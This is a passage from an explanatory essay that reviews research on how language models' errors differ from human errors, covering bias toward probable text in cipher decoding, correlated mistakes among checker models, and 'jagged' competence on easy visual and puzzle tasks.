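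This habit helped with probable words. On rot-13, GPT-4 made at least one mistake in the letters of 84 probable words but still gave the right final answer for 55 of them. Some of these corrections may have come from memory, since Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could sometimes go straight from a familiar coded word to its solution. On rot-4, where memory probably helped less, GPT-4 still corrected its mistakes on 34 probable words and only one improbable word.

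Preferring likely text is therefore a heuristic in the usual sense. Most encoded messages consist of real words, so a decoder that prefers real words will correct many of its own mistakes. It will also make a correctly decoded password or unusual surname wrong by changing it to something more likely.

GPT-4 needed to write the letters down to improve. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as when it answered at once. Yet even when it wrote the letters down, its final answer often differed from them.

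### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 wrote out its steps because it was prompted to. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on some of the original tasks.

In decoding ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4 did much worse, ranging from 13% to 51%. The gap was larger for o1-preview, at 45 percentage points compared with 38, but the two gaps are hard to compare because GPT-4's accuracy could not have fallen much below 13%. The effect clearly persisted in a model trained to reason.

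OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported its length. On all four tasks that varied output probability, the model tended to write more before giving an improbable answer than a probable one. This suggests that improbable answers took more work even when the model got them right.

The effect of task frequency was much weaker. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, though it generated far more text for the rare version. Scores that high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding the common rot-13 cipher than the rarer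 rot-12, but only when the decoded sentence was not very probable.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference for likely text could survive this kind of training. It could affect the model as it writes, or how the model chooses between possible chains of thought. Prabhakar's results with GPT-4 show that the preference can take effect as late as the final answer. Outside researchers couldn't check this with o1-preview because they couldn't read its reasoning steps.

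### Do current models still do this?

The test of o1-preview appears to be the latest published use of the original tasks. There seem to be no results for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in current models.

The formula suggests that the effect should be smaller in better models, because they should estimate the likelihood more accurately. If they get nearly every question on the original tests right, those tests won't detect the effect even if it still exists. Researchers would have to make the tasks harder, as they did for o1-preview, and also stop the models from running code, which would decode any of these messages perfectly.

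Two 2026 studies examine related questions in small open-weight models. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) asked whether answers to which a model assigns higher probability are more often correct. They used Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and six standard tests of mathematics, programming, medicine and other subjects.

When Zenn and Geiping compared answers to different questions in the same test, more probable answers tended to be correct more often, and this relationship was strongest in mathematics. But when they compared 32 answers to the same question, the relationship disappeared on average in every test except the mathematics one. Methods that made a model produce more probable text didn't reliably make it more accurate.

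Zenn and Geiping measured the probability of an answer given the question, which combines the likelihood and the prior, whereas McCoy's output probability is the prior alone. If fluent wording raises the probability of some wrong answers, that could explain why Zenn and Geiping found that a model's most probable answer to a question is often wrong. Their experiment can't confirm this, though, because it didn't vary the fluency of the correct answer while keeping the task the same.

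Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) returned to shift ciphers in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, giving three models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so any consistent preference had to come from the model. The models preferred different shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the shift of 3 traditionally attributed to Julius Caesar. Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely.

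This supports the idea that models start with expectations about which version of a task they face. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure how well the models decoded anything. A model that tended to write certain numbers regardless of the question would also give similar results. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to leading models.

### Do people do the same?

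McCoy and colleagues tested no people, and they acknowledge that they can't make strong claims about how people and models differ without testing both under the same conditions. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than models are, because people can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one procedure to every version of a task. But they also cite evidence that people do better on tasks they have practised than on similar new ones, and that people find probable sentences easier to read.

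"Embers of Autoregression" recommends studying a model on its own terms first, then asking whether people share its weaknesses. Tests that psychologists designed around human mistakes are good at finding mistakes that people and models share, but they may miss mistakes only models make. For example, someone writing a cipher test for people would have little reason to vary how probable the decoded sentences were.

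But psychologists use the same formula to explain how people understand language. *Noisy-channel* theories start from the fact that speakers make mistakes and listeners mishear. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* explains that a listener who hears an odd sentence weighs how probable each possible intended sentence is against how easily an error could have turned it into the one they heard.

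Qian and Levy (2026) tested this theory in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* by asking about 220 people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant one gift and chosen the wrong verb, or meant several gifts and left off an "s". In "The rug under the chairs are handmade from wool and silk", the writer is much less likely to have meant several rugs, so the verb is probably wrong.

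Another group rated how likely someone would be to say each correct version. The more plausible the nouns were as written, the more often people corrected the verb (a correlation of 0.60). A statistical model that combined plausibility with the frequency of different grammatical errors predicted people's corrections better than either factor alone.

Qian and Levy also estimated how heavily people weighed plausibility, on a scale where 1 matches the measured probabilities exactly. The estimate was 4.1 when they used people's ratings and 0.56 when they used probabilities from GPT-2, an early language model. People seem to rely on plausibility too much by the first estimate and too little by the second, so the study doesn't settle whether they share GPT-4's excessive reliance on it.

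These participants were supposed to correct the sentences, so favouring the likely version was part of doing the task well, whereas GPT-4 was told to decode what was there. Tasks in which people have to report or check exactly what someone wrote offer a closer comparison.

People make similar mistakes in those tasks. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes several studies in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. People also make errors about who bit whom in "The dog was bitten by the man". Researchers disagree about whether people misinterpret the sentence or understand it correctly but make a mistake when answering a question about it.

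Proofreading provides more evidence. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave students a 14-page passage about Al Gore that contained 40 misspelled words. Some students saw a misspelling of "system" after "solar", which makes the word easy to predict, and others saw it after "cosmos", which doesn't. Students missed more misspellings in predictable words, even in an experiment where they were told to read only for errors.

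*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that proofreaders have even more trouble with errors of grammar or meaning than with misspellings. Someone checking GPT-4's decoded message would probably miss "changed", because it is spelled correctly and makes more sense than the right word.

People may also have a preference for round numbers like the models'. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people added up a series of numbers that came to 4,100. Only 70 got it right, and 184 answered 5,000. But the paper treats this error as perseveration, a tendency to keep repeating something after it has stopped being appropriate, so people could have arrived at a rounder number for a different reason from the models.

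These results make it hard to argue that a preference for likely text is unique to language models. But they come mostly from reading, where people usually look for meaning and few examine every letter. A person decoding a shift cipher can ignore meaning altogether. If people still turned "chanted" into "changed" while decoding letter by letter, they would resemble models much more closely.

Researchers could test this by giving people the words Prabhakar and colleagues used, along with a printed alphabet and a pencil. Participants would write each decoded letter and then copy out the word, and the researchers would score the letters and the final word separately. When GPT-4 correctly decoded the letters of an improbable word on rot-4, it still got the final word wrong two thirds of the time. People would probably make this mistake far less often, because copying seven letters from a page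 requires almost no memory.

People might still do better on common words by guessing. Someone who has decoded "marin" may guess "mariner" and skip the last two letters, which would save time on real words but cause errors on nonsense. The experiment would therefore need a second condition in which participants are told to decode every letter without guessing. If the gap disappeared, that would show people could stop guessing when asked. The models would need the same instruction and practice examples. Otherwise the comparison would repeat the mistake that Andrew Lampinen found in the tests of nested sentences, where only the people had received training.

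## Are a model's errors harder to predict than a person's?

McCoy and colleagues used output probability to predict, before running their tests, which answers GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Few users would have guessed that it would decode "chanted" as "changed", so an error that surprises most people can still be predictable to someone with the right theory.

A pupil who has not learned to carry makes errors that are predictable in three ways. The errors cluster on sums that require carrying, so the pupil gets 42 + 37 right and 46 + 37 wrong. Ordinary people can foresee them, since a parent who has seen one such mistake will expect another on a similar sum. A theory can also predict them, in this case down to the exact answer. If the pupil adds each column and forgets the carried 1, the answer to 46 + 37 will be 73. A model's errors could be predictable in some of these ways and not in others.

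### Are the errors scattered?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people and models go wrong in different places. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery.

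According to Schneier and Sanders, a model's mistakes seem to come at random times and don't cluster around topics. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident either way. Their essay gives examples but no measurements, and they acknowledge that people share some of this behaviour. For instance, rewording a question changes people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers to prompts.

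The point about confidence has some support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for a researcher's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Only the disagreement between the answers gave any sign of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders recommend checking for such disagreement by asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words, though few people would tolerate being questioned this way.

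### Do models fail where people fail?

If a model's errors were spread evenly across questions, knowing how hard people find a question would not help predict whether the model will miss it. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *KCSAT-ML* with 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, using each question's error rate among hundreds of thousands of candidates.

The candidates' error rate explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when reasoning was switched on. So models tend to fail on questions that people find hard, but most of the variation has other causes. The number of points examiners assigned to each question explained less of the variation, 15% with little or no reasoning and 5% with reasoning.

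Two models with similar scores can also differ in where reasoning helps them. Park and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model made errors more often than the candidates did, first with reasoning off and then with it on. They then subtracted the drop in this share on easy questions from the drop on hard ones. The result was +24.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, although the two reached comparable accuracy. This measure doesn't show which questions a model still misses. A model can also overtake the candidates more easily on the hard questions, because at least 76% of candidates got those wrong.

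The highest-scoring models make too few errors for anyone to find a pattern in them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 99.4%, missing two of 339 questions.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with models that accept images. The six tasks included vocabulary, arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes. The better models tended to do worse on the same tasks as the children, though their results matched the children's less closely than the results of two random halves of the children matched each other. For single questions within a task, the correlations between models and children were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better at addition, for example, and models at fractions.

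Tan and colleagues also compared which wrong answers each group chose. In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about other people's beliefs, the smallest models chose much as the less able children did, and larger models matched the more able children better. On vocabulary and visual patterns, the match depended more on the model. Their measure heavily penalises a model for never choosing an option that some children chose. A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore look unlike children even if most of them chose that answer too.

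A model's errors can also cluster around things unrelated to how hard people find a question, such as its language. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) asked 14 models to match proverbs to everyday situations. The models scored 12 to 52 percentage points lower in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese than in English, though the English test used different questions and may have been easier.

The wrong answers also followed a pattern. For each situation, Haj Ahmed and Grissom included a wrong proverb that resembled the right one, and models that answered incorrectly chose it disproportionately often, especially the stronger ones. In one Japanese question, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out. The right proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Of the seven models that got this wrong, four chose a proverb about the value of experience. No people took the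 test, so we can't tell from it whether they would choose the same wrong proverbs.

### Working back from a wrong answer to a rule

You can know which questions a model will miss without knowing what wrong answers it will give. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules behind wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

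LeGris and colleagues first removed wrong answers that were probably misclicks or copies of a grid on the screen. For each puzzle, they started with a short computer program that carries out the correct rule. They gave a language model this program and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines so the program would produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept only those whose output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two different cells on all but the smallest grids. In the puzzle about shapes, one of the programs they kept selects the rightmost object instead of the least common one.

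This method reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. The recovered programs were usually simpler than the correct ones. Editing a program tends to shorten it anyway, because changing one line can make others unnecessary, so the researchers also ran the procedure on correct answers as a control. On puzzles where people had written the correct programs, the programs recovered from wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for those recovered from correct answers.

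About 21% of the reproduced attempts followed a rule that fitted some of the examples but not all. These rules fitted the first examples more often than the last ones, perhaps because people settled on a rule early and stopped checking. LeGris and colleagues note that the pattern could also arise if puzzle designers put the simpler examples first. A further 1.7% of attempts followed a rule that fitted every example but did not give the expected answer for the new grid. Counting those as errors of reasoning seems harsh.

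The researchers then applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B and to GPT-OSS-120B, which has three settings for reasoning effort. People solve about 60% of these puzzles on a single attempt.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
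| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |

Models oversimplified as people did, and GPT-OSS-120B did so less when it reasoned for longer. The oversimplification figures come from the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made errors, so they don't merely reflect easier puzzles dropping out as accuracy rose. The most common error for both people and models was using the wrong feature of the grid, such as an object's position when its rarity mattered.

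People and models still failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with a model's at 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Part of the agreement among models is unsurprising, because three of the four model settings use the same network. Arthur's study of explanations for everyday events found closer agreement between people and models, so the size of the gap probably depends on the material.

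LeGris and colleagues also used the recovered programs to train classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. For the two settings that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance.

This can be true even though Studdiford and Lupyan found that stronger models resemble people less. They measured which questions a model gets wrong, while the classifiers compared the wrong rules that people and models used on the same puzzle. A strong model can avoid most human errors and still oversimplify in a human way when it fails. The classifiers also had fewer errors to work with for the stronger models, and they covered only the half of the errors that the method could reproduce, which may leave out the strangest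 ones.

A recovered program explains an answer afterwards. It doesn't tell anyone beforehand which of many simpler rules a model will use.

People's and models' memory errors look less alike. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 without a mistake. To get any errors, the researchers had to ask the models to imitate a person with limited memory. The models' wrong answers had the right number of digits 87% of the time, often with only one or two changed in the middle. People's wrong answers had the right number 55% of the time. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people and 56% for the models.

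Because the models were imitating people, these figures are weak evidence of how models fail in ordinary use, but they do show that models are poor at predicting human mistakes. In a follow-up experiment on which texts people would remember best, the leading models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly.

### Can people foresee a model's mistakes?

Most users guess what a model can do from seeing it answer a few questions, without recovered programs or exam statistics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses. Each respondent estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

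People revised their expectations sensibly enough that a small language model could predict the changes. When a model got a chemistry question wrong, for example, people became less confident that it could answer one about metabolism. But the models they were judging didn't always perform as people expected. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly, then got basic arithmetic wrong.

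Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched the performance of eight models. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, the score for each question is

- b if the model is right
- α(1 − b) if the model is wrong

α is the weight given to a wrong answer relative to a right one. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and worst at α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. Its successes had made people too confident about questions it would miss. But the difference at α = 99 was small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca), and the beliefs came from a statistical model of the survey answers.

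In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues compared forecasts about models with forecasts about people. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their predictions about the next answer were more often correct for people, both when they were confident it would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Because respondents didn't know which answers came from a model, they applied the same expectations to both, and these fitted people better. This is the most direct evidence that model errors surprise people more than human errors do, but it covers only two subjects and models that are now obsolete.

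Other experiments suggest where people's expectations go wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for a person is hard for a model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

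People's judgments still help predict a model's errors. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict how an image classifier would mislabel a picture, although some errors surprised them. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. Human experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty indicated the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did.

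No one seems to have published a repeat of Vafa and colleagues' comparison with 2026 models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes for people to foresee, and users have had two more years to learn what to expect, so the gap could have widened or narrowed.

### When a second model misses the same mistake

A common safeguard against errors that users can't foresee is to have another model check the answer. This works only if the second model doesn't share the error. Suppose two checkers read 10,000 false claims. One wrongly accepts 10% of them and the other wrongly accepts 5%, so the better checker alone would let 500 through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

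p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both checkers accept 0.10 × 0.05 of the claims, which is 50. In tests of models' written verdicts, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25. With that value, both checkers accept about 213. The second opinion then cuts the undetected errors to a bit under half, where independent checkers would have cut them to a tenth. In the worst case, the weaker checker shares every error of the better one, and all 500 get through.

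Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. In one version of the test, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy also mattered, and it varied a lot from pair to pair.

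Asking two models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If both models accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, they share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, this check can't distinguish them from two models that agree on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, the detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds.

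Larger studies find the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers usually include a tempting wrong option, which people would presumably agree on too. A few of the questions may also have faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which every model gave the same answer.

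Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail together. Chen (2026) tested 67 leading models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the share predicted by a statistical model of their correlations. A system that chooses among those models' answers could therefore get at most 94.8% right.

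People share errors too. Fewer than 1% of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants got the stew question right, so asking a second person would rarely have helped. But a few models can make decisions that many people used to make. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the difference is legitimate, since good judges should agree about weak applicants, but an applicant whom the models misjudge is unlikely to get a different result from another firm.

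The correlation between people and models on ARC puzzles is low. If they fail on different problems, a person may catch errors that a second model would miss, even if the person is less accurate overall.

### In what sense are the errors alien?

The evidence is against calling models' errors "alien" if that means random. The errors cluster by difficulty, by language and around tempting wrong options, and models from different companies often make the same errors. When models fail at ARC puzzles, many of the wrong rules they infer are simplifications that people also make.

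"Unpredictable" fits a model's errors better if it means that experience with people is a poor guide to them. A user who sees a model solve one problem expects it to solve a similar one, as a person would, and the tests on older models suggest that this expectation fails more often for models than for people. The remedy is to test the model itself on many questions of the kind it will face. But the detector built by Gorbett and colleagues lost much of its accuracy on new data, so even a good record of a model's past errors may not help predict where it will fail on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

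## Why can a model solve very hard problems and miss easy ones?

Users' expectations of a model fail most visibly when it shows jagged competence, succeeding at tasks people find hard while failing at tasks people find easy. Models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

### A frontier that users can't see

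The word "jagged" comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who wrote in a 2023 paper of a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024, as O'Toole recounts in *Phrase* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the term "jagged intelligence" for much the same thing. His example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across the idea before.

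The 2023 paper described an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One assignment had 18 small tasks on creating and marketing a product. According to a summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% higher-quality work. The other assignment was a business case that required comparing a spreadsheet with interviews, which the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

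The experiment measured consultants using GPT-4, so the drop in their performance reflects their trust in the model as well as its mistakes. It shows that skilled people can do worse when they don't know where the frontier lies. It can't show how common tasks beyond the frontier are, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. GPT-4 was also long obsolete by the time Organization Science formally published the study in March 2026 (Harvard, 2026).

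By then the idea was spreading beyond research. In April, The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) used it to explain why AI was advancing quickly in mathematics and programming but lagging in other areas. In June, Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) in The Yale Review illustrated it with a problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Adding irrelevant details like the small kiwis made several models do much worse. However, Mitchell cites no human scores on these problems, and arithmetic teachers will know pupils who would subtract the five.

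To test whether competence is jagged, you need a definition of "easy". You could rank a set of tasks by how many people fail them, then rank the same tasks by how often a model fails them. The model's competence is jagged to the extent that the two orders differ. If both kinds of difficulty roughly follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the share of pairs of tasks that the two rankings put in opposite orders is

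arccos(r) ÷ π

On the Korean entrance exam, people's error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.52. The formula then gives about 33%, so in one pair of questions out of three, models would do better on the question that people find harder. Even two groups of people whose results correlated at 0.95 would differ on which question was harder in one pair out of ten. A few striking reversals are therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, and a collection of funny failures from social media can't settle whether models are unusual.

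### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by new models. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the posts to identify 23 separate skills, such as counting objects or following an instruction that forbids something, and then wrote new questions for each skill.

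A question could become a "seed" only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model would look absurd for failing it. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

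The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. A family consists of a seed and three variations, which, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. Models had to answer without code or web searches. Kelly and colleagues scored them in several ways:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct.
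- pass@4 is the share of prompts that a model gets right at least once in four attempts.
- pass⁴ is the share of prompts that it gets right in all four attempts.
- Family pass⁴ is the share of families in which it gets all four prompts right in all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

Family pass@4, the more lenient score for families, measures only whether the model can succeed within four attempts. The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass⁴.

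The 18 models tested included some of the cheaper and faster ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on family pass⁴, with 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

A fall from about 97% to 85.8% sounds alarming, but 16 correct answers are a lot to ask for. With independent errors, a model whose accuracy is p would pass a family with probability p¹⁶:

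- 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52
- 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

Models with these single-attempt scores should therefore have passed between 52% and 72% of the families, but they passed many more. A model with independent errors would need to get about 99% of single answers right to reach 85.8%.

This happens because the errors cluster. Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong, or 0.35 per family of 16. All of these errors fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, so each failed family averaged 0.35 ÷ 0.076, or about 4.6, wrong answers. Independent errors would have given about 1.2. Each prompt accounts for only four of the 16 answers, so in at least some of these families Astra must have missed more than one version of the question. It had trouble with particular tasks, and changing the details of the question often didn't help.

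Yet even the weakest model solved at least 98.5% of the task families within four attempts. This suggests that the models mostly have the ability but use it inconsistently, although some of the successes could be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses between three, four and five mugs will sometimes be right.

### What the exam can show about people

These scores can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the exam contains only questions that at least one model had already failed. The five models used to choose the seeds in May and June 2026 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Astra is newer than all of them and passed most families built from their failures. This suggests progress, but at least one older model had also failed the questions that Astra still got wrong.

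Kelly and colleagues also used human results to select the questions. Faisal reports that for each seed question, at least three of four human raters had answered correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored 96% to 98%, so they beat the average rater on questions that people are supposed to find easy. The comparison isn't exact, because the raters' results cover only the seeds, while the models' scores also include the variations.

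The models' 85.8% can't be fairly compared with the raters' 90.8%, because a model passes a family of questions only if it gets all 16 right, while the raters' figure is for single answers. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would pass only 21% of the families (0.908¹⁶). People's errors presumably cluster too, so the real figure would be higher. But anyone answering 16 versions of the mug question would also get bored and make mistakes unrelated to ability.

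The exam gives better evidence about where models are weak. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Some of this imbalance comes from the exam's design, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain images, but a prompt with an image still produced about twice as many wrong answers as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

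### A network that can solve only scrambled puzzles

What is hard for people can differ from what is hard for a model, even in a very simple system. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a network from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square to put the numbers in order.

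Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols give the starting board. Each symbol after that names the tile that moves next, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and its solutions became the training text. The network, the same type as the one behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do with ordinary text. To make it play, Bhatia gave it the 16 symbols of a new board and let it continue the sentence.

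Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. Bhatia then tested the trained model on 3,000 boards it had never seen. It made the same moves as the conventional program on 2,996 of them and found a different solution on two more. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The network made several moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. The network gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%, so a developer who rechecked only uncertain answers would have missed them.

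The training boards explain this. Most random arrangements need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a set of a million boards will probably contain none of those. Only three boards are already solved or one move away, and the chance that even one of them appeared in the training set is about one in 3.5 million. The easiest puzzles were therefore out of distribution for this network, even though the hardest were ordinary. Bhatia points out that people learn in the opposite direction, from easy puzzles to hard ones.

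The sentences the network learned from recorded only the starting board and the moves, not the later boards. Every solution passes through an easy board just before the end, so in one sense the network had met such boards a million times, but it had learned to make the last move only after a scrambled start and a long series of other moves. An easy board at the start of a sentence was therefore a new input. A person sees the same tiles however they got there.

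This shows that imitation alone can make a system good at hard problems and bad at easy ones. Astra may miscount objects for a different reason, because its developers trained it on far more varied material and didn't rely only on imitation. Bhatia's network could presumably learn the easy boards from a few added examples, which is one way developers can fix an embarrassing failure once people notice it.

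### Other sources of unevenness

Gaps in the training data may explain part of this for large models too. People write calculus textbooks, but they seldom write down how many mugs are on a table everyone can see. But these gaps can't be the only cause, because developers now do a lot more training after the imitation stage.

Much of that training rewards checkable answers in mathematics and programming, the areas in which models are furthest ahead. A checkable answer can't be enough for models to do well at a task, because the number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as the answer to an equation. Developers also have to set the task, and they have more commercial reason to set programming problems than mug-counting ones.

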